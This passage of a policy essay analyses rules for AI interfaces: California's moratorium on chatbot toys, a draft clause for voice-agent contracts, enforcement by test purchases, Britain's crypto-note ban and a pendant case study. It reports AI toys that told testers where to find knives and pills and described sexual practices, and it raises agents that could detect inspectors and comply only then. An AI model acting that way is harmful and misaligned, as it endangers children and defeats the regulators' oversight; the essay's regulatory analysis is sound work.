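The most direct evidence came from a 2025 report by PIRG, a network of consumer groups that includes CALPIRG. The legislative analyses in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) describe the report as covering four toys, three of which used OpenAI's models. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. When a researcher raised a sexual topic, it described practices in detail and introduced new ones. CALPIRG's own letter mentions tests of three toys. CALPIRG wrote that all three would tell a child where to find dangerous objects and that parental controls were limited or absent. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its models, yet companies were selling such toys for children as young as three.

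These tests prove that some toys were unfit for sale, but not how often a child would hear such an answer, because adults asked the questions and sometimes steered the conversation. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. FoloToy temporarily withdrew Kumma after the report, which suggests that the company saw the answers as a defect it could fix.

Legislators also heard evidence about different products. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot, and 33% of young people in one survey used AI companions for social interaction. The boy used a phone app. SB 867 does not apply to apps, so a child who cannot buy a talking bear may still talk to the same model on a tablet.

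### An incapable interface, or unwritten standards?

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban treats a toy with good filters and parental controls the same as one with neither. Companies have no reason to compete on safety, because no level of safety makes the toy legal. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, also feared that the bill would cover tutoring tools, but it was commenting on the version of the bill that applied to under-18s.

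Its warning about foreign competitors is only partly convincing. The ban on sales applies to foreign toys too, but the ban on manufacturing also stops a Californian company from making toys for children in Texas, which a Chinese company can still do.

Some safeguards may not work in a toy for very young children, though the problem lies more in pairing a chatbot with a user that young than in the toy. California already requires companion chatbots to tell users known to be minors that they are talking to AI. A three-year-old may not understand this from a toy bear, just as the FTC's staff doubted that young children could understand what an advertisement was. The child would understand it no better from a tablet.

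Dangerous answers, by contrast, are an ordinary defect that a tester can measure with the method described earlier for estimating rare failures. If 100,000 toys each give 50 answers a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 500 dangerous answers daily. Software simulating a child could ask a toy 30,000 varied questions, and if none of the answers were dangerous, the tester could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. It is much harder to measure whether years of friendship with a chatbot affect how a child makes friends.

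SB 867 therefore rests mainly on standards that nobody has written yet. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, acknowledges this in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, where he describes the bill as a "pause button" that allows time to get protections right. A pause is defensible here because children have plenty of other toys and the possible harm is serious. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a wider bill, AB 1064, partly because it might have kept minors from using conversational AI altogether. SB 867 avoids this problem by not covering apps.

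The Reason Foundation's best objection is that legislators may be no closer to a standard in 2031. SB 867 does not require any agency to write one or fund research. Read literally, it prohibits a California university from building a chatbot toy for a supervised study with children, which would produce the kind of evidence needed to decide whether the ban should end. An exemption for approved research would solve that problem.

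### Laws on AI toys elsewhere

Padilla's office calls the moratorium the first of its kind in the United States. The EU instead allows companies to sell connected toys if they meet certain conditions. Its new Toy Safety Regulation, which will apply from August 2030, requires manufacturers to consider the risks these toys pose to children's mental health before selling them. Article 5 of the AI Act already prohibits AI that exploits a child's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A toy that urged children to do something dangerous could break this rule, but one that was merely unhelpful would not.

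The European approach lets good toys reach children and gives companies a reason to improve them. But it depends on manufacturers knowing how to assess psychological risks, and they lack the same evidence California lacks.

### Which devices could pass

| Use | Result | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker with a wake word | Can pass | Limit false activations, sound a tone when it starts sending, and delete mistakes |
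| Sensor that detects a fall or an alarm | Can pass with local processing | Allow it if no speech leaves the device or stays on it |
| Glasses that describe the scene to a blind wearer | Can pass if they discard images at once | Require a signal whenever they store or send images |
| Glasses that film | Can pass if bystanders notice the signal | Require a light that the camera cannot work without, and test it on strangers |
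| Pendant that records everyone all day | Fails | Prohibit it unless it discards other people's speech |
| Secret listening through a child's watch | Fails | Prohibit the function, not the watch |
| Companion chatbot in a toy for young children | Unknown | Pause sales while researchers test it |

The blind wearer needs a camera but rarely needs a recording. The glasses or a phone can often process images without keeping them, if the device has enough computing power. If an image has to go to a server, the company should delete it as soon as the answer comes back and let inspectors check that it does.

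A pendant could similarly keep only its wearer's words. The notes would be less complete, but the wearer would still have a record of what they promised and could add the rest from memory. For a deaf person who needs live captions of what others say, the device could show each sentence and then erase it. People who want a full record of a meeting can still use an ordinary recorder if everyone present agrees.

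## Draft the rule, enforce it and plan its end

A rule works better if it describes the function that people need and the interface lacks than if it names a type of product. A law against "AI pendants" would be easy to evade, because a manufacturer could put the same microphone in a brooch. It would also ban a pendant that discards everything its wearer's friends say. A rule based on the missing function would cover the brooch and still allow the safer pendant.

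### A model clause

Currency trades are a good subject for such a rule, because the customer has no right to withdraw afterwards. If a legislature had evidence that customers make serious mistakes when they agree to these trades by speech alone, it could write:

1. A trader must not conclude a contract under this section through an interface that does not let consumers review the main terms at their own pace, return to any of them and keep an unaltered copy before the contract binds them.
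2. This section covers financial contracts that give a consumer no right to withdraw and could cost the consumer more than €500 in a day.
3. It does not apply when the consumer closes or reduces an existing investment, or chooses an accessible alternative that the regulator has approved.
4. The regulator must exempt an interface if an independent test shows that at least 90% of ordinary users know the price and the most they could lose, and that their scores on the other main terms are within five points of those of people who read them.
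5. This section ends after four years unless the legislature renews it. A year before that date, the regulator must publish a report on consumers' losses, including losses in the channels they used instead.

Paragraph 1 does not mention AI, voice or screens, so a human salesperson who sends nothing in writing breaks it just as an AI agent does. This avoids the legal problem of singling out AI. An AI agent complies if it sends the terms and waits for the customer to open them.

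The €500 threshold leaves out small purchases such as holiday money. It applies to a day's total so that a trader cannot avoid it by splitting a trade. The exception for closing an investment protects people whose losses are growing quickly, since making them open a document first could cost them more than it saves. Advice and price quotes stay legal, as under the model loan rule.

Paragraph 4 lets a company win an exemption with a design that nobody has thought of yet. The company should pay for the test, but the regulator should choose the laboratory, or companies will look for a lenient one.

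The sunset is the riskiest part, because a useful rule could lapse while legislators are busy. The compulsory report reduces that risk and provides evidence for renewal. California did not require such evidence when it set an end date for its ban on chatbot toys.

### Should the law name a technology?

*Technological neutrality* is the principle that rules should not favour one technology over another. The economic reasoning, as Kamecke and Koerber (2008) explain, is that the market rather than the state should decide which technologies succeed. But in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) points out that people who invoke the principle mean different things by it. A rule can be neutral in its wording and still favour the technology its drafters had in mind, as Germany's order-button rule favours websites.

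*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that a rule naming a technology usually covers both too much and too little, and rewards companies for finding another way to do the same harm. Its example is the EU's law on genetically modified organisms, which has long regulated plants according to how breeders altered them. A crop with much the same trait as a regulated one could escape the main rules if breeders had used an older technique, such as radiation.

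Specific rules also give companies more certainty and make compliance easier for inspectors to check, according to *From Principles to Rules* (2024). If the law only describes a result instead of naming a component to install, a small company may have to guess which technology would achieve it, as *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) observes. A rule may also need to name a technology because the harm comes from the technology itself. For example, a limit on software that makes thousands of calls at once has to mention automation.

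Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, suggests combining abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically. For the model clause, the legislature would keep the general wording and the regulator would publish examples. A call would pass if the customer opened the terms on a phone during it, but not if the terms came afterward by letter. Small companies could copy an approved example, and others could take the test. Naming a technology in the statute makes sense only if that technology causes a harm that older ones do not.

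### How bans go wrong

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A company adds a token screen to escape the definition | Few customers use the screen, and those who do cannot find the terms | Test what customers can do, not which parts the device has |
| Customers move to a worse channel | Sales and complaints rise there after the ban | Measure both channels beforehand, then extend or lift the ban |
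| The rule protects established firms | New companies rarely apply for an exemption | Charge for tests in proportion to sales, and publish every decision |
| The ban catches harmless uses | Complaints come from users with no record of harm | Limit the ban by use and size of loss, and add exceptions |
| Nobody reviews a temporary ban | No agency is collecting data | Fix an end date, and fund a report before it |

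A pendant with a 24-character display would technically have a screen, but a 450-word notice would fill it more than 100 times. The model clause would not accept this display because customers could not easily return to a term. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act has a broader remedy. According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's chapter on digital fairness. The Commission could also add new manipulative designs to the act's list of banned practices without a new law. Such powers help against evasion, but a regulator should also publish examples so that companies know the limits in advance.

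Testing costs can protect established firms even if nobody intends it. A €60,000 test works out to 6 cents per customer for a company with a million customers, but €30 per customer for a start-up with 2,000.

### Finding breaches when the product can change overnight

A voice agent's software may change the day after an inspector approves it. Annual inspections are therefore too slow, and the regulator needs several ways to see what customers are getting now.

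The most direct check is a test purchase. EU consumer authorities can already buy goods and services under a false identity. If an agent breaks the rule in 5% of sales, 60 test purchases have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Two a day would reach that number in a month, and would catch a change that affects every customer on the day it takes effect. The accounts, voices and payment cards should seem ordinary, because a company that recognised an inspector could make its agent follow the rule only for that purchase. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted.

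Logs cover the sales that inspectors do not see. For each contract, the company should record the software version and when it sent the terms, when the customer opened them and when the customer agreed. It does not need to keep the whole conversation, and doing so would create a new privacy risk. Because a company could falsify these entries, it should file a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body. The inspector can then compare the log with the 60 purchases whose details the regulator already knows.

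App stores and payment networks can stop a seller that ignores the regulator. EU product safety law gives online marketplaces two working days to remove a dangerous product when an authority orders it. App stores could have a similar duty for unlawful software, and card networks could refuse payments for a banned type of sale once the regulator identifies the seller. A removal order should name the function at fault, because removing a whole app might also cut off a customer's access to existing investments. Sellers should be able to appeal quickly.

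Rules are harder to enforce against foreign companies. A proposal that accompanies the Digital Fairness Act would require companies outside the EU to appoint a legal representative in the EU, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). This would help against a large company that wants to stay in the European market, but not against a criminal who never registers.

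The regulator needs the power to recall a function as well as a device. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and fixed them with a remote software update. Companies should keep the last version that passed the tests so that they can restore it quickly when a new one fails.

### Britain lifts its ban on crypto notes

An *exchange-traded note* is a debt security that tracks the price of something else and trades on a stock exchange. A crypto note lets investors follow the price of bitcoin without holding any. On 6 January 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, banned the sale of these notes and of crypto derivatives to retail customers. The ban covered a product rather than an interface, but it is a useful example of what leads a regulator to change its mind.

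The FCA's *Prohibiting the sale to retail clients of investment products that reference cryptoassets* (2020) argued that retail customers could not value cryptoassets reliably. Opponents sent in valuation models, but these valued the same asset at anything from $0 to $50,000. The FCA also pointed to crime, extreme price swings and the lack of a real investment need. It expected the ban to save customers between £19 million and £101 million a year, down from an earlier estimate of £75 million to £234 million. It attributed the fall largely to new limits on trading with borrowed money, a milder measure that had removed much of the harm before the ban began.

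The FCA still rejected every milder alternative. It said that warnings would not make the assets easier to value, and that customers could not prove they understood assets that nobody could value. It set no end date, but said it would consider a review if "robust evidence" showed that market changes had dealt with the causes of harm.

On 8 October 2025 the FCA lifted the ban for notes that trade on a recognised UK exchange and kept it for derivatives. According to the FCA's *Information for firms looking to offer crypto exchange traded notes*, sellers need an approved prospectus, must not offer incentives, and must assess whether the product is appropriate for the customer. They must also give risk warnings and a cooling-off period. The FCA was now relying on the kinds of warning and test it had considered inadequate five years earlier.

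| Concern in 2020 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Customers cannot value cryptoassets | The FCA called the notes "more mainstream and better understood", but published no new valuation study |
| Crime and market abuse | Britain had tightened its rules on crypto advertising and money laundering, but the underlying markets were still largely unregulated |
| Extreme price swings | The FCA said these continued |
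| Customers may switch to unregulated products | Riskier crypto products had become increasingly available |

The last row seems to have mattered most. The FCA's *Quarterly Consultation CP25/16* (2025) explained that retail customers could buy coins directly or buy products that used borrowed money, often with less protection than a listed note offered. About 12% of British adults owned cryptocurrency by 2025, up from about 4% in 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA opens retail access to crypto ETNs* (2025). The ban probably did not cause the increase, but it kept new investors away from one of the better-regulated options.

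The FCA's priorities had also changed. When it announced the plan, it said it wanted to support the growth and competitiveness of Britain's crypto industry and to "rebalance our approach to risk". Of 80 responses, 95% broadly supported the plan, according to the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 132* (2025). That figure is weak evidence, because the FCA had imposed the ban even though 97% of the 527 responses in 2019 opposed it.

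The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2025), which advises the FCA, agreed that it was inconsistent to leave riskier products on sale. But it thought the original problems remained and wanted stronger protection for every crypto product instead of wider access to one. The panel was right that the evidence did not meet the test the FCA had set in 2020. The FCA still had a good reason to lift the ban, since a ban does little for customers who can easily buy something worse. The model clause therefore requires a report on losses in the channels people used instead.

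The FCA could have made a stronger case by comparing the losses of British customers who bought coins directly with the losses of customers in countries that allowed the notes. It also did no cost-benefit analysis of lifting the ban, and exempted the change from its usual monitoring because it considered the effects minor. That leaves a gap in monitoring as access widens. In June 2026 the FCA proposed letting certain investment funds hold up to 10% of their assets in crypto notes, according to Investment Week's *FCA plans to allow Ucits funds to indirectly invest in crypto* (2026).

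### A pendant that listens and shops

Suppose a company sells 200,000 pendants in Germany, each with a microphone, a small speaker and a light, but no screen. Each pendant listens for 12 hours a day and sends the sound to the company's servers. If the wearer says "we're nearly out of detergent", it orders more without replying. It also reorders non-prescription medicines, such as ibuprofen. All the figures in this example are invented.

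| Function | Volume per month | Problem in tests | Scale per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening all day | 36 million encounters with bystanders | 69% do not realise it is recording | 24.8 million encounters |
| Reordering household goods | 2 million orders, averaging €18 | 3% are wrong | 60,000 orders |
| Reordering medicines | 100,000 orders, averaging €12 | 2% are the wrong product or strength | 2,000 orders |

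**Safeguards.** Bystanders need to know that the pendant is recording before it stores their speech. Buyers of household goods need the price, a chance to confirm or correct the order, and a receipt. Buyers of medicines also need any warning that applies to the person who will take them.

**Measurement.** As sold, the pendant fails all of these tests. The regulator asks the company for its best screenless prototype, which says, "Detergent, €9.80. Say 'buy' to pay." In a test with 500 users, 94% know the price, above the 90% pass mark, and the users catch three-quarters of the wrong orders. The original pendant's silence was therefore an ordinary defect that the company could fix without adding a screen.

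Medicine warnings are harder. Only 55% of 500 listeners can name the warning that matters to them, against 74% of 500 people who read it on a phone. The 19-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, so it clearly exceeds the five points allowed.

The wearer's phone can serve as a second channel. A receipt sent there gives household buyers a record. For medicines, the phone can also show the warnings and block the order until the buyer says who will take the medicine and what else that person takes. In a simulation with 1,000 risky orders, such as ibuprofen for someone on a blood thinner, this phone check stops 80% of them, compared with 35% for a spoken version. Bystanders have no comparable protection because the company has no way to message them.

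**Cure.** A brighter light and a regular tone raise the share of bystanders who notice the recording from 31% to 58%, still far below 90%. A redesign works better by having the pendant process sound on the device and discard every voice except the wearer's. A laboratory plays it 3,000 recordings of other people, and it keeps none. The true failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 36,000 encounters a month, so the laboratory plays 300,000 recordings. With no failures, it can be 95% confident that the monthly number of failures is below 360. The pendant now misses a fifth of the shortages it used to detect, but that loss is small compared with the gain in everyone else's privacy.

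Reading back household orders cuts errors from 60,000 to 15,000 a month. If customers recover half the money, the average loss falls from €2.70 to 68 cents per user. Ten confirmations of 10 seconds each therefore save about €73 per hour spent confirming, which makes it worthwhile to require read-back as a condition of access. The bank also enforces a limit of €250 a month in case the pendant starts ordering without asking.

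Suppose that ordering medicines through the pendant is worth 50 cents per order to customers, or €600,000 a year, and that unchecked orders would cause €1.2 million of harm.

| Rule for medicines | Benefit | Cost of check | Remaining harm | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all orders through the pendant | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Allow with a spoken check | €600,000 | €0 | €780,000 | −€180,000 |
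| Allow with a phone check | €600,000 | €150,000 | €240,000 | +€210,000 |

The phone check is better than a ban, but the spoken check is worse than a ban even if it costs nothing. But the simulation measured only whether people cancelled risky orders, so the regulator should also track reports of injuries.

**Legality.** Germany's law on hidden recording devices probably already prohibits the original listening function. The household conditions largely apply existing EU duties to show the price and obtain agreement. A total ban on ordering medicines through the pendant would be hard to defend, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in the 2003 DocMorris case that Germany could not prohibit all mail-order sales of non-prescription medicines. But EU law lets member states set conditions on distance sales to protect public health. Germany would normally have to notify the Commission of its draft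 before adopting it.

The medicines rule could read: "A pharmacy must not accept an order through an interface that does not let the buyer review the warnings at their own pace and answer questions about the person who will take the medicine." It would exempt conversations with a pharmacist, which would also help buyers who cannot use a phone screen. The rule would end after three years, but a spoken check could qualify earlier if it stopped at least 75% of risky orders, within five percentage points of the phone check.

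| Function | Decision | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording everyone all day | Prohibit | A signal that 90% of strangers notice in time |
| Listening only to the wearer | Allow | Tests find other people's speech in storage |
| Reordering household goods | Allow with a spoken price, agreement, a receipt and the bank's limit | More than 1% of orders are still wrong |
| Completing medicine orders by speech alone | Prohibit for three years | A spoken check stops 75% of risky orders |
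| Preparing medicine orders for approval by phone or with a pharmacist | Allow | Injuries are more common than with ordinary online orders |

The company can make all these changes through a software update, so customers can keep their pendants. If 4% of the pendants have not installed the update after two weeks, 8,000 will still be recording bystanders. The company's servers should then reject audio from those pendants.
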